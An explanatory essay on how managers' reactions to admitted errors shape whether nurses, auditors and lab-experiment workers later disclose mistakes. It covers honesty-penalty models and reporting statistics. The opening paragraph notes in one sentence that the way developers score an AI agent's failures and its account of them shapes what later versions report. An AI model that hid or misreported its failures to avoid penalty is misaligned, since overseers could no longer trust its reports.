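# How leaders' reactions to disclosed mistakes shape later reporting

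## What counts as a reaction, and why report counts mislead

People who make a mistake at work are often the first to know about it, and sometimes the only ones. They can tell the person in charge or keep quiet. Researchers in organisational behaviour, patient safety, accounting and economics have studied what influences that choice, and much of their work concerns how managers treat people who speak up. When a manager reacts to one person's admission, the rest of the team learns something about how they would be treated if they admitted a mistake. A similar problem arises in training AI agents, where the scores developers give to failed work, and to the agent's account of the failure, change what later versions report.

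Suppose a hospital nurse realises that she gave a patient twice the prescribed dose of a drug. The patient is unharmed and nobody else has noticed, but she tells the nurse manager. One manager might ask how she could have been so careless and put a note in her file. Another might thank her, have a doctor check the patient, and ask what made the error possible, and so learn that the ward stocks two strengths of the drug in nearly identical vials. A month later, a colleague makes a dosing error that only he knows about. Does he tell the manager, and how much does that depend on which manager he has?

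Nurses on different teams in the same hospital can expect different reactions when they report a mistake. Edmondson (1999) quotes two such nurses in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. One explained that mistakes with such toxic drugs are serious, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager". The other said, "You get put on trial!"

### The terms

*Disclosure* means telling the person in charge about one's own mistake when it could have stayed hidden. Admitting an error after an audit has found it does not count, and neither does reporting a colleague. *Reporting propensity* is the probability that someone who has noticed their own mistake discloses it. If ten nurses notice that they gave a wrong dose and five tell the manager, the propensity is 50%. The same nurse may disclose on one ward and keep quiet on the next, so propensity is not a fixed trait.

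A *punitive response* leaves the person who disclosed a mistake worse off, through blame, lost pay, discipline or public criticism, for example. It need not involve a formal penalty. A nurse in one of the stricter hospital units that Edmondson studied recalled being "made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. The definition doesn't depend on the manager's motive, so a telling-off counts even if the manager thinks of it as teaching.

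A *learning-oriented response* uses the disclosure to repair the damage and prevent a repeat, without making the person worse off for disclosing. People easily confuse this with letting the matter go. A manager who says "don't worry about it" and does nothing has not made the nurse worse off, but the two vials are still side by side in the cupboard. A learning-oriented manager may ask a lot of the nurse: help in putting things right, a full account of what happened, perhaps retraining. *For Auditors, the Blame Game is the Losing Game*, from Smith School of Business, describes accounting firms with a learning culture, where the office corrects the error and passes the lesson on to everyone who might make the same one. Hannes Leroy of the University of Leuven, who led a study of Belgian nursing teams, says in Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk*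 that earlier research indicates a safe climate needs both high standards and constructive reactions.

Retraining is hard to classify because it takes time and can feel like a punishment. A reasonable test is whether the nurse would have had to retrain however the error came to light. If so, she is retraining because of the mistake, not because she disclosed it. But even when the requirement is fair, a nurse who is confident that nobody will ever find out has a reason to stay silent, because she expects silence to spare her the retraining. In *The Honesty Penalty*, Sloof, Tait and van de Ven (2026) call the extra punishment for disclosing a mistake rather than hiding it an *honesty penalty*.

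In *The Role of Psychological Safety*, Edmondson (2019) says that a good leader appreciates the person who spoke up, tries to take the stigma out of failure, and sanctions clear violations, up to dismissal. She argues that fair sanctions strengthen a team's confidence, but the article does not test that claim, and a worker who voluntarily disclosed a violation would still be worse off for having done so. She thinks such cases are rare. When she asks managers what share of the failures in their organisations deserve blame, they usually say about 1 to 4%, but when she asks what share people treat as deserving blame, they say 70 to 90%. The gap is large, even though these are informal answers from audiences and not survey results.

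*Leader inclusiveness* covers more than reactions to mistakes. Nembhard and Edmondson (2006), in *Making it safe*, introduced the term for what a leader says and does to invite others' contributions and show that they are valued. They thought both parts were necessary. Without an explicit invitation, junior staff keep assuming that nobody wants their view. If a nurse accepts the invitation and gets a cold answer, the invitation has probably done little good. They distinguish inclusiveness from coaching (giving feedback and helping a group work well) and from participative leadership (sharing decisions with subordinates). Inclusiveness is narrower than either and concerns situations where status differences keep people quiet, as when a respiratory therapist doubts a senior doctor's plan.

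Inclusive leaders can still be strict. A doctor can ask everyone on the ward for their opinion and still insist on exact doses. A leader can also welcome ideas but be harsh about mistakes. This matters when interpreting the evidence that links inclusive leaders to teams whose members feel safer, because the three survey questions Nembhard and Edmondson used cover initiative, input and respect for others' opinions, but not mistakes.

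*Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that members can speak up, including about mistakes, without having it held against them. A leader's conduct may produce this belief but is separate from it. Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from cohesiveness, since members of a close-knit group may be especially reluctant to contradict one another, and from permissiveness or constant cheerfulness. She also says it goes beyond trust, which one person can have in another, because it describes a climate that most of the team perceives in roughly the same way. A team may be mistaken in this belief if it feels safe because nobody has yet disclosed anything serious.

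*Error-management climate* is what members of an organisation expect to happen when an error comes to light. *Reporting Self-Made Errors* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2013) contrasts open climates with error-averse ones. In an open climate, people accept errors as part of everyday life as long as someone learns from them and they don't recur. In an error-averse climate, people who admit errors or are caught making them get blamed. *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator* (Gold, Gronewold and Salterio, 2010) adds that people in open climates analyse errors thoroughly and care about correcting them, so openness doesn't mean indifference to quality. Error-management climate overlaps with psychological safety but covers only errors, while psychological safety also covers questions, disagreement and requests for help. Researchers also usually apply error-management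 climate to a whole office or organisation.

### Who learns from a reaction

A nurse who discloses a mistake knows more than anyone about the consequences for her. She hears the tone of her manager's response, and later she sees which shifts she gets and what her appraisal says. If the manager thanks her in front of the team but marks her down in her appraisal, she knows about both reactions, while the rest of the team may only ever know about the thanks.

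Colleagues who saw the exchange have less information, but there are more of them. Nembhard and Edmondson note that team members watch leaders closely for signs of what is acceptable. Edmondson proposes that people come to think of mistakes as survivable when they have seen other people's mistakes, as well as their own, met with interest and appreciation. *When inclusive leadership promotes innovation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to suggestions and concerns, arguing that employees who observe a constructive reply are more likely to believe that speaking up is safe.

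Some colleagues only hear about a manager's reaction, because they were on another shift or joined the ward a year later. The account they hear may have lost or gained details. A public humiliation is probably talked about more widely than a quiet word of thanks, because it makes a better story. If so, a manager who punishes people in meetings and thanks them in private will have a worse reputation than her average conduct deserves.

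Julie Morath, who became chief operating officer of a children's hospital in Minneapolis in 1999, seems to have understood that colleagues also need to see how leaders react to a disclosed mistake. She introduced a policy of "blameless reporting" with confidential reports, which protected the person disclosing but would have left colleagues with little to see. Edmondson recounts that she also held meetings after failures, where staff from several disciplines looked for contributing causes together, and led as many as 18 focus groups. The meetings and focus groups gave people who had disclosed nothing a chance to see how the hospital treated bad news.

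### Reports and errors

It would be natural to judge all this by counting reports. If the ward with the second manager files more error reports than the ward with the first, though, a hospital director might well conclude that the second ward is the dangerous one. The count depends on three quantities:

reports = errors × share noticed × reporting propensity

Suppose the staff on a hospital ward notice every wrong dose they give. In the first year they give 100 wrong doses and disclose 20% of them, which produces 20 reports. In the second year, under a new manager, they give 80 and disclose 50%, which produces 40 reports. Reports double even though errors fall by a fifth, because the share disclosed rises by a factor of 2.5 (0.8 × 2.5 = 2). If the two years were reversed, reports would fall by half, which would look like an improvement even though patients received 20 more wrong doses.

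The point goes back to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996). Edmondson expected better-led hospital units to have fewer drug errors, but across eight units in two hospitals over six months, the units that rated their nurse manager's coaching higher had more detected errors, with a rank correlation of 0.74. She concluded that their members were more willing to report. In support of this, the correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, and not statistically significant, for errors that investigators also found by reading charts. With eight units, this evidence is only suggestive, and Edmondson said that her data could not separate actual errors from detected ones.

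The example above assumed that staff notice every error, which is optimistic. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report from the inspector general of the US health department, followed up harm events that the office had already identified among hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Hospitals had recorded only half of them. In many cases staff did not regard the event as harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. Not every harm event involves a mistake, so these figures don't directly measure the share of mistakes that staff notice, but they show that an event can go unrecorded without anyone deciding to hide it. Suppose staff on each of two wards make 100 errors. If staff on the first ward notice 50 and disclose 40% of those, they file 20 reports. If staff on the second notice all 100 and disclose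 20%, they also file 20. A kinder manager could increase disclosure on both wards, but half the errors on the first would still go unreported until staff learned to recognise them.

A manager's reaction can also change all three quantities at once. Blame might reduce errors by making people more careful, but it might also discourage them from double-checking work or from reporting the errors they find. A learning-oriented manager who gets the vials relabelled should eventually see fewer errors and therefore, other things equal, fewer reports. So the count should fall whether a ward has fixed its problems or its staff have become frightened.

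English hospital data show that report counts can have little to do with safety. All staff in the National Health Service can report incidents they observe, their own or others', to a national system set up in 2003. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, counted 66,931 reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 for 2013 alone. More staff were using the system, which is a more likely explanation for the rise than care becoming many times more dangerous. They also found essentially no correlation (−0.01) between hospitals' reporting rates and their risk-adjusted mortality in 2011. Regulators were then using reporting rates to assess hospitals, and the paper advised against it.

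Local studies run into the same difficulty. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* describes an emergency department where reports went up after it introduced a new reporting tool for its doctors. The paper's main stated limitation is that the true number of errors was unknown. The department could calculate reports per patient visit, but not the share of errors that were reported.

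### What the studies measure

To observe reporting propensity directly, a researcher has to know about mistakes that the person in charge doesn't know about. This is hard to arrange in a hospital but fairly easy in a laboratory. In the experiments by Sloof and colleagues, participants do a task, learn privately whether they made a mistake, and choose whether to tell a manager who can cut their pay. The experimenters see every mistake, so they can count the hidden ones. These experiments measure *actual disclosure* with money at stake, which is the closest match to the definition above. However, the setting is artificial, because the "manager" is another participant and nobody's career or patient is at risk.

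Other experiments measure *stated intention* by describing an office and an error and asking what would happen next. Gold and colleagues gave such a scenario to more than 190 auditors and asked about willingness to report. In their 2013 paper, they measured what people believe *others* would report, which may get franker answers but is even further from measuring actual disclosure. Interviews with Dutch auditors in *Walking the Talk?* give some reason for caution about what professionals say of themselves. The auditors expressed an open attitude to learning from errors but also described defensive habits that came from fear of repercussions.

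Staff surveys measure *perceived climate*. According to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, a summary from an American association of nurse leaders, 64% of respondents in a 2024 survey of 445 US hospitals said that leaders treat staff fairly after mistakes and emphasise learning from them. This is useful but records only perceptions, and some surveys combine several perceptions into one score. AHRQ (2026), the federal agency behind these questionnaires, defines one score in its medical office survey as covering both whether staff are willing to report mistakes and whether they feel that mistakes are held against them. A researcher who has only the combined score cannot test whether that feeling affects willingness to report.

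In surveys that measure them separately, a non-punitive response to error and frequent reporting do not always go together. *Patient safety culture in a university hospital emergency department in Switzerland* compared the department's answers with published results from Sweden, Germany and the United States. The Swiss department scored well on non-punitive response but was among the lowest on how often staff said they reported errors. The American respondents had the lowest score for non-punitive response and the highest for reporting. The differences were not tested statistically, and countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence against the idea that blame suppresses reporting. But it is a reason for caution about inferring reporting behaviour from scores for non-punitive response.

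*Recorded reports* reflect real behaviour with real consequences, but they don't show how many errors occurred in total. Howell and colleagues found that English hospital organisations whose staff saw them as punishing people involved in incidents had somewhat lower reporting rates, with a rank correlation of −0.18. This fits the theory that punishment discourages reporting, but the association is weak and on its own can't rule out that those hospitals had fewer incidents to report. Records are more informative when something suddenly changes the expected consequences of disclosure, such as a publicised punishment or a new legal protection, because the number of errors is unlikely to change that fast.

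## Why a reaction changes the next decision to report

Zhao and Olivera (2006), in *Error reporting in organizations*, divide the process into three phases: detecting an error, assessing the situation and choosing a response. A nurse who alone knows about his dosing error has already detected it. To assess the situation, he has to guess what his manager will do if he tells her, and his best evidence is how she reacted the last time someone told her about a mistake.

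### Costs and benefits of disclosure

Research on error sharing has mostly assumed that employees weigh drawbacks against benefits, as Zhang, Zhao and Yin (2024) note in *When leaders acknowledge their own errors, will employees follow suit?* The main benefit is timely repair. If the nurse speaks up now, a doctor can check the patient before the drug does any damage. Most of that benefit goes to the patient and the ward, so it influences the nurse only to the extent that he cares about them or would suffer himself if things went wrong.

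Repair also requires somebody to act on the report. In *To hide or not to hide?*, Baader, Bowen and colleagues (2024) name fear and futility as the two deterrents to reporting. In their experiment, they varied whether people could report a mistake anonymously and how likely the organisation was to respond. Tackling both deterrents raised reporting by about 20 percentage points, and each measure made the other more effective. A manager who reacts kindly but does nothing about the problem reduces the fear but still gives people reason to think reporting is futile.

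Reporting a mistake can bring punishment and loss of image. Silence can also bring punishment, because the mistake may be discovered, and a manager who can't tell who caused a bad outcome may blame everyone a little. The honesty penalty is only the extra punishment for disclosing. It can be close to zero under a strict manager who discovers nearly every mistake and punishes it the same whether or not it was reported. Under a mild manager who learns of mistakes only when people report them, the penalty is the full punishment she gives those people.

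Damage to a person's image is harder to estimate. *Does employees' proactive error sharing impair or enhance leader trust*, in the Journal of Management Studies, summarises two field studies and an experiment on how leaders judge employees who share their errors. Leaders rated them lower on ability but higher on integrity, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. Sharing severe errors lowered ability ratings more and raised integrity ratings more. Sharing errors that co-workers would not normally see, and that employees could therefore have hidden, also helped integrity ratings. Hiding a mistake to protect one's image may therefore be a poor choice on average, though that won't reassure a nurse whose next promotion depends on looking competent.

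### A model of blame and credit

Sloof and colleagues model these considerations with one manager and two workers. Each worker makes a mistake with a fixed probability and, as in their experiments, chooses whether to disclose it. The manager chooses between an ambitious project, which always fails if either worker made a mistake, and a backup project that pays a modest amount regardless. The ambitious project sometimes fails through bad luck too, so a failure doesn't prove that a worker hid a mistake. After the project's result is known, the manager can cut each worker's pay at no cost to herself.

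Sloof and colleagues assume that she punishes out of frustration at what the team missed, and goes easier on a worker whose honesty saved something:

p = w_b · b · (π_S − π_F) − w_h · h · Δπ

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | the cut in one worker's pay | to work out |
| w_b | how heavily the manager weighs blame | 0.1 |
| b | the worker's share of the blame: the chance that he alone made a mistake, plus half the chance that both workers did | depends on who discloses |
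| π_S | pay to each team member if the ambitious project succeeds | 10 |
| π_F | pay to each if it fails | 2 |
| w_h | how heavily the manager weighs honesty | 0.2 |
| h | the worker's share of the credit: 1 if only he discloses, ½ if both do, 0 if he keeps quiet | depends on who discloses |
| Δπ | what disclosure saves: π_B − π_F if it makes the manager switch to the backup, which pays each member π_B = 4 | 2 |

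Two beliefs of the manager's complete the example. When only one worker discloses, suppose she knows that the other made no mistake. When neither discloses and the project fails, suppose she is 90% sure that somebody made one, so that each worker carries 0.45 of the blame. (In the full model she would work out both beliefs from how often workers err and how often they own up.)

A worker who is the only one to disclose then loses 0.1 × 1 × 8 − 0.2 × 1 × 2 = 0.40. If both keep quiet, each loses 0.1 × 0.45 × 8 = 0.36. If both disclose, each loses 0.1 × 0.5 × 8 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.20.

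| Who discloses | Each worker's loss, π_S = 10 | Team's loss, π_S = 10 | Each worker's loss, π_S = 20 | Team's loss, π_S = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| One worker | 0.40 for him, 0 for the other | 0.40 | 1.40 for him, 0 for the other | 1.40 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.40 |

When success is worth 10, the team's total punishment falls from 0.72 to 0.40 if one member admits a mistake. That member loses 0.04 more than he would have by keeping quiet, while his teammate is not punished.

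The penalty is larger if the teammate was going to disclose anyway. The manager would then switch to the backup without hearing from the second worker, so the second worker's disclosure repairs nothing and raises his own loss from 0 to 0.20. Sloof and colleagues define the honesty penalty as the average over the two cases, weighted by how likely each is. If the teammate discloses 30% of the time, the penalty is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.20, or about 0.09.

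On money alone, the worker should still disclose, because he also gains 2 in pay whenever his is the only disclosure. At the same 30%, that gain is worth 1.40 on average, more than the penalty. The repair gain also exceeded the penalty in the first laboratory experiment by Sloof and colleagues, but workers still hid many mistakes. The researchers suspect that concern for image kept them quiet.

In the example, the conflict between team and individual depends on how much the manager values honesty (w_h). It exists only when w_h is between 0.04 and 0.22, and this manager's value of 0.2 is near the top of that range. Below the range, a lone admission increases even the team's total punishment. Above it, the lone discloser loses less than he would by keeping quiet.

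If success pays 20 and everything else stays the same, the lone discloser loses 1.40 and each silent worker loses 0.81, so the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.59. To close it, the manager would have to raise w_h to about 0.5. The gap grows because blame increases with the prize the team missed, while credit depends on what the repair saves, which is still 2. Sloof and colleagues therefore predicted that higher stakes deter disclosure, but their laboratory experiments did not support the prediction.

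The prediction is also narrower than it sounds, because "stakes" refers to the missed prize. Suppose success is still worth 10 but failure is worth 0 instead of 2. Workers can then be blamed for more, but they can also save more by owning up. The lone discloser now loses 0.20 and each silent worker loses 0.45, so disclosing is the better choice. Whether a more damaging mistake is harder to admit depends on how the manager balances blame against credit.

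Silence can also sustain itself in the model. Suppose each worker makes a mistake half the time, a team that makes none succeeds 80% of the time, and success is worth 10. A manager who hears of no mistakes should then choose the ambitious project only if she thinks workers disclose at least 21% of their mistakes. If she thinks they disclose fewer, she chooses the backup whatever anyone tells her. A worker who admits a mistake to her would be blamed and fix nothing, so he keeps quiet, which confirms her belief that workers disclose few mistakes. With the same numbers, a team in which everyone discloses and the manager takes silence to mean there were no mistakes is just as stable.

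### What colleagues learn from one reaction

Unlike workers in the model, who know how the manager weighs blame and honesty, real workers have to infer it from what they have seen and heard. The following example uses illustrative numbers to show how much one reaction can change a reasonable person's view of the manager.

Suppose a worker thinks that 30% of leaders are punishers, who punish 80% of the admissions they hear, and that other leaders punish 10%. The first thing he sees his new leader do is punish a colleague who admitted a mistake. Out of 100 leaders, he would expect 24 of the 30 punishers and 7 of the other 70 to react like that. Since 24 of those 31 leaders are punishers, his estimate of the chance that she is one rises from 30% to 77%. His estimate of the chance that she would punish his own next admission rises from 31% to 64%.

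Kind reactions can undo this. One would lower his belief to 43%, and a second to just under 15%. But each requires someone to admit a mistake. If everyone on the team has drawn the same conclusion, and nobody discloses when the chance of punishment is above one half, the team sees no kind reactions and the belief stays at 77%.

The order of a leader's reactions matters a lot, because a harsh first reaction can stop people from disclosing again, and then they never see a second. If they saw every reaction, one harsh and one kind would lead to the same estimate, 43%, in either order. A leader who is not a punisher has a 10% chance of starting on a bad day, and her team may never find out that it was one. If a punisher happens to react kindly first, her team keeps disclosing and soon learns that she does punish.

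People who think too well of something keep trying it and correct their mistake, but people who think too badly of it stay away and don't find out they were wrong. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect. Someone who has burnt a hand on one stove may avoid all stoves and never discover that most are cold.

The effect can occur even when people still report occasionally. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that trying something less often after a bad start is enough to bias beliefs about it. In his example, a learner twice samples an option whose true average value is zero. The learner then samples it ten more times if the first results were good on average, but only once more if they were bad. About 59% of such learners end up with a negative average, because one more sample does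 little to offset a bad start. Even ideal Bayesian learners, whose beliefs are right on average, mostly end up too pessimistic.

Denrell's proofs concern learning in general, though he suggests that the effect may help explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. The effect is probably weaker in a team than for someone learning alone, because when one person risks admitting a mistake, everyone who sees the reaction can learn from it. Leaders can also break a silence without waiting for someone to take that risk. Zhang and colleagues examine leaders who acknowledge their own errors, on the theory that employees learn from example as well as from calculation. A formal promise of protection, such as a law, might also give people a reason to speak up that doesn't depend on the reactions they have seen.

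### Whether leniency makes people careless

The main objection to sparing people who admit mistakes is that fear of punishment makes them careful. A nurse who knows he won't be punished for a mistake he admits has one less reason to read the label twice. Sloof and colleagues can't answer this objection with their model because they assume that the probability of a mistake is fixed, however hard people try.

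*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) argues that a lower penalty for people who report their own violations can encourage reporting without weakening deterrence. Suppose the fine is 1,000 and inspectors catch one violator in five, so that hiding a violation costs 200 on average. If the authority charges 200, or slightly less, to anyone who comes forward, violators will come forward. A person deciding whether to break the rule still faces a cost of about 200, so deterrence is unchanged, and inspectors no longer have to look for people who have confessed. The paper also applies the argument to accidents, as when a firm takes precautions against a chemical leak and must report one if it happens.

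Applied to a hospital ward, this argument supports reducing the punishment for a nurse who admits a mistake, but not waiving it. The nurse is still punished, but the honesty penalty is zero because admitting the mistake is no worse on average than hiding it. The size of the reduction depends on how likely the mistake was to be discovered. If only one in fifty hidden dosing errors is ever discovered, and discovery brings a punishment of 1,000 units, then hiding an error brings an average punishment of 20 units, and admitting it should bring no more than that. A manager who waives those 20 units as well gives up very little deterrence, because there was hardly any to start with.

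The objection is stronger for mistakes that nearly always come out. A full pardon would then remove most of the reason for care and give the manager information they were about to get anyway. Kaplow and Shavell make the same distinction for criminals who confess, arguing that the reduction in punishment should be large while the police have little evidence and small once they have a lot.

The right discount is hard to set because people differ in what they know. Kaplow and Shavell note that some violators underestimate their chance of being caught, and others have good reason to think it low. A discount based on the average chance will not persuade either group. Their basic model also leaves out repair, which they mention only as an extra advantage when early news of a toxic spill helps to contain it. On a ward, repair may be the main reason for wanting to know about a mistake, and it justifies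 a bigger discount than deterrence alone would.

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, account for effort and conclude that the objection is partly right. In their model, an employee decides how hard to work on a project and then learns privately how likely it is to succeed. He can warn his boss if the prospects are bad. If she responds only by insuring herself against failure, for instance by licensing another firm's technology, the project still runs to its end and she can pay him according to the result. He loses nothing by warning her, and he has as much reason to work hard as before. But if she cancels the project, she never finds out how it would have ended, so she loses her evidence of how hard he worked.

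Few employees would warn their boss that their project was likely to fail if she would then cancel it and pay them no more than for a failure. Levitt and Snyder therefore find that the best contract pays most for success, least for a failure without warning, and something in between for a warning that leads to cancellation. The bonus for a warning equals the bonus for success multiplied by the chance of success below which the boss cancels. If she cancels below 30% and success earns a bonus of 10, a warning earns 3. An employee who sees exactly a 30% chance of success is indifferent between a certain 3 and a 30% chance of 10, and at any lower chance he prefers to warn her.

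The bonus for a warning also protects people who didn't try, so the bonus for success has to rise to keep them working. In an example that applies Levitt and Snyder's formula to invented numbers, an employee works hard only if it raises his expected pay by at least 1. If he is lazy, his project's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. If he works hard, it is the better of two such draws. When the boss never cancels projects, a success bonus of 6 is enough to make him work. When she cancels projects with less than a 30% chance of success, she has to pay 7.7 for success and 2.3 for a warning. When she cancels those below 50%, she has to pay 12 for success and 6 for a warning.

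Because acting on bad news is this expensive, Levitt and Snyder advise the boss to commit in advance to letting some doubtful projects continue. Being too busy to interfere can serve as that commitment. A boss who can't commit may do better not to ask for warnings at all.

An admitted mistake differs from a gloomy forecast because the manager learns what the employee did wrong. After the doctor treats the nurse's patient, nobody will know how ill the overdose would have made the patient, but the manager still knows that the nurse gave the wrong dose. She knows only because he told her, so using the admission against him would discourage later ones. To keep people careful without punishing admissions, she needs evidence from another source, such as spot checks. Levitt and Snyder treat monitoring as a substitute for paying for warnings, and expect employers to prefer it where it is cheap, as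 with bank tellers.

Managers can also reward disclosure too generously. Sloof and colleagues assume that workers can report only mistakes they have made. They note that without this assumption, a large enough reward for honesty would lead workers to invent mistakes or make them on purpose. In the example, a lone discloser starts to earn a bonus once w_h passes 0.4, but he would still have little reason to wreck a sound project for it, because switching to the backup would cost him about 4.4 in expected pay. Most employees have no such share in the result. If a hospital paid nurses a bonus for every error they reported, some would probably report errors that never happened, and the hospital would struggle to tell those reports from real ones.

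## Laboratory experiments with real payments

Sloof and colleagues tested their model in three studies, registering their hypotheses in advance. Two were laboratory experiments in which managers could take real money from workers. The third, a scenario study with no real workers, tested whether people in a manager's position assign more blame for costlier mistakes.

### A mechanic's bonus

For the scenario study, the researchers recruited 243 Americans online and asked them to imagine supervising a small drinks factory. A mechanic services the bottling machine and sometimes uses the wrong oil, because two bottles look alike. He notices the mistake when he puts the bottle back. If he tells the supervisor, a technician can fix it and the factory still makes $400 that day. If he hides it, the machine breaks down and the factory makes nothing. Worn parts also stop the machine on about two days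 in ten, so the supervisor can't be sure that a breakdown was the mechanic's fault.

Some respondents read that a normal day brings in $600, and others that it brings in $10,000. Both groups then recommended a bonus between $0 and $2,000 for each of three outcomes, knowing that the average bonus for a mechanic was $1,000.

| Outcome | Mean bonus, $600 day | Mean bonus, $10,000 day |
|---|---|---|
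| No breakdown | $1,185 | $1,233 |
| Mistake disclosed and repaired | $874 | $674 |
| Breakdown, nothing disclosed | $408 | $377 |

As the model predicts, respondents were harsher on a disclosed mistake when more was at stake. The mechanic who admitted his mistake got $200 less with high stakes than with low stakes, and his average blame rating rose from 4.6 to 5.2 on a nine-point scale. But he still did much better than a mechanic who kept quiet, by $466 with low stakes and $297 with high stakes. Respondents therefore rewarded honesty rather than penalizing it, though the reward was smaller when the mistake cost more.

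Respondents gave the lowest bonuses to mechanics whose machines broke down without a report, including those who had done nothing wrong. The money was imaginary, which may make it easier to be generous or harsh.

### Two workers and a manager

In the first laboratory experiment, 264 people worked in teams of one manager and two workers. Each round, the workers had 60 to 75 seconds to finish 20 small tasks. They added or multiplied two numbers between 1 and 10, or saw the name of one colour printed in another and clicked on one of the two colours. A single wrong answer or unfinished task counted as a mistake for the whole round. The researchers chose tasks that looked easy so that managers would blame workers for mistakes, and they showed managers the correct solutions to make the tasks look even easier. Workers still made a mistake in 51% of rounds.

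The rest of each round followed the model, using the payoffs from its worked example, in euros. Workers who disclosed a mistake told both the manager and the other worker. The manager then chose between the ambitious project and the backup. The ambitious project failed one time in five even when nobody had made a mistake. The manager could take up to €2 in total from the two workers. Everyone saw how much each worker lost, but nobody found out about hidden mistakes.

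Workers hid 34% of their mistakes. Hiding them was expensive because managers chose the backup about 95% of the time after a disclosure and the ambitious project about 95% of the time without one. Before punishment, members of teams that disclosed a mistake earned €3.88 on average, compared with €2.17 for members of teams that hid one.

Managers punished teams less when someone disclosed a mistake. They took an average of €0.60 from these teams, compared with €0.84 from teams whose ambitious project failed without any disclosure. But when only one worker disclosed, that worker bore about 85% of the punishment, losing €0.54. A worker who had also made a mistake but kept quiet lost €0.09, about as much as workers lost after a successful project. One worker's admission therefore seems to have cleared the other of nearly all suspicion.

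On average, disclosing a mistake cost a worker €0.18 more in punishment than hiding it, a statistically significant honesty penalty. The team totals allow a rough breakdown of this penalty by what the other worker did. If both workers kept quiet and the project failed, each lost about €0.42, and a worker who disclosed alone lost about €0.12 more than that. If the other worker disclosed, keeping quiet cost €0.09 and also disclosing cost about €0.30, because managers deducted about the same total whether one worker disclosed or both did. As in the model, disclosing was least attractive to a worker whose teammate was going to disclose.

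This may be why the mechanic in the scenario gained from honesty and the workers in the laboratory didn't. The mechanic worked alone, so he received all the credit for coming forward and had no silent colleague to compare himself with. The laboratory teams as a whole also gained from honesty, but most of the remaining punishment fell on the person who had spoken up.

### Stakes and stable teams

Every participant played ten rounds with low stakes (€10 for success) and ten with high stakes (€20). Workers hid 33% of their mistakes with low stakes and 35% with high stakes. The researchers had expected high stakes to increase hiding, but in a regression on the same data the increase was 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.6. A true increase of more than about six points is therefore unlikely. The honesty penalty was €0.22 with low stakes and €0.13 with high stakes. The researchers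 had predicted a change in the opposite direction, but the difference was not significant.

The experiment also compared participants who kept the same team for ten rounds with participants who joined a new one every round. The honesty penalty was €0.24 in both groups. Workers hid 36% of their mistakes in stable teams and 32% in changing ones, again not a significant difference. Sloof and colleagues had expected less punishment and less hiding in stable teams, because a manager who will work with the same people again earns more if they disclose their next mistake too, and so has a reason to punish them less.

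This second null result matters more to the question of how a leader's reactions affect later reporting, because workers can learn what their own manager is like only in a stable team. It is also less precise. The regression estimate is compatible with anything from about 8 points less hiding in stable teams to 13 points more, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

The punishments in the first experiment may have been too small for these effects to appear. About 70% of managers took the full €2 at least once, and some may have wanted to take more. So the researchers ran a second experiment with 144 new participants, in which managers could take up to €12 and the gap between low and high stakes was much wider. Workers received a base wage of €12 per round on top of the project's payoff, and everyone changed teams every round.

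| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for success, low / high stakes | €10 / €20 | €8 / €40 |
| Pay for failure | €2 | €0 |
| Pay from the backup project | €4 | €2 |
| Most a manager could take from a team | €2 | €12 |
| Mistakes hidden | 34% | 43% |
| Mistakes hidden, low / high stakes | 33% / 35% | 42% / 44% |
| Loss of a sole discloser | €0.54 | €1.99 |
| Loss of a silent worker whose teammate disclosed | €0.09 | €0.50 |
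| Mean honesty penalty | €0.18 | €0.17 (not significant) |
| Honesty penalty, low / high stakes | €0.22 / €0.13 | €0.27 / €0.08 |

Higher stakes made no difference to whether workers hid mistakes here either, even though success paid five times as much in the high-stakes rounds. Workers hid more mistakes overall than in the first experiment, perhaps because they feared the larger punishments, but the difference could be due to chance.

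Workers who were the only ones to disclose lost nearly all of the €2 that the backup project had just earned them. But workers who kept quiet also lost money when the project failed, so the average honesty penalty was only €0.17. This was not statistically different from zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that the penalty had disappeared. In the regression for this experiment, the penalty with low stakes was €0.04 with a standard error of €0.34, which is consistent with either a substantial penalty or a substantial reward.

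Managers made little use of their new power. They took the full €12 in 7% of cases after a disclosure and 23% of cases after a failure with no disclosure. In half of the failures with no disclosure, they took nothing.

Higher stakes made people harsher in the scenario but not in the laboratory. The researchers suggest that managers may have distinguished accidents from slacking, so a larger loss didn't make the worker more to blame. They call this explanation suggestive because they didn't vary workers' intentions. It also can't be the whole explanation, because the mechanic's mistake in the scenario was an accident too. People may also be more restrained when they are taking real money from a real person.

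### Why workers hid mistakes at a loss

In the first experiment, a participant who was the only one to disclose could expect to gain €2 from the repair, so an honesty penalty of €0.18 doesn't explain why anyone hid a mistake.

Workers do not seem to have been counting on each other to own up. Sloof and colleagues calculate that doing so would make financial sense only for a worker who was at least 93% sure that the other would make a mistake and disclose it. The actual chance was about 34%, and workers' own survey estimates imply about 37%. In the second experiment, workers who expected others to disclose more were more likely to disclose themselves, with a correlation of 0.57, which also points away from free-riding. They may have thought it fair to do what others did, or those who hid mistakes may have excused themselves afterwards by supposing that everyone else did the same.

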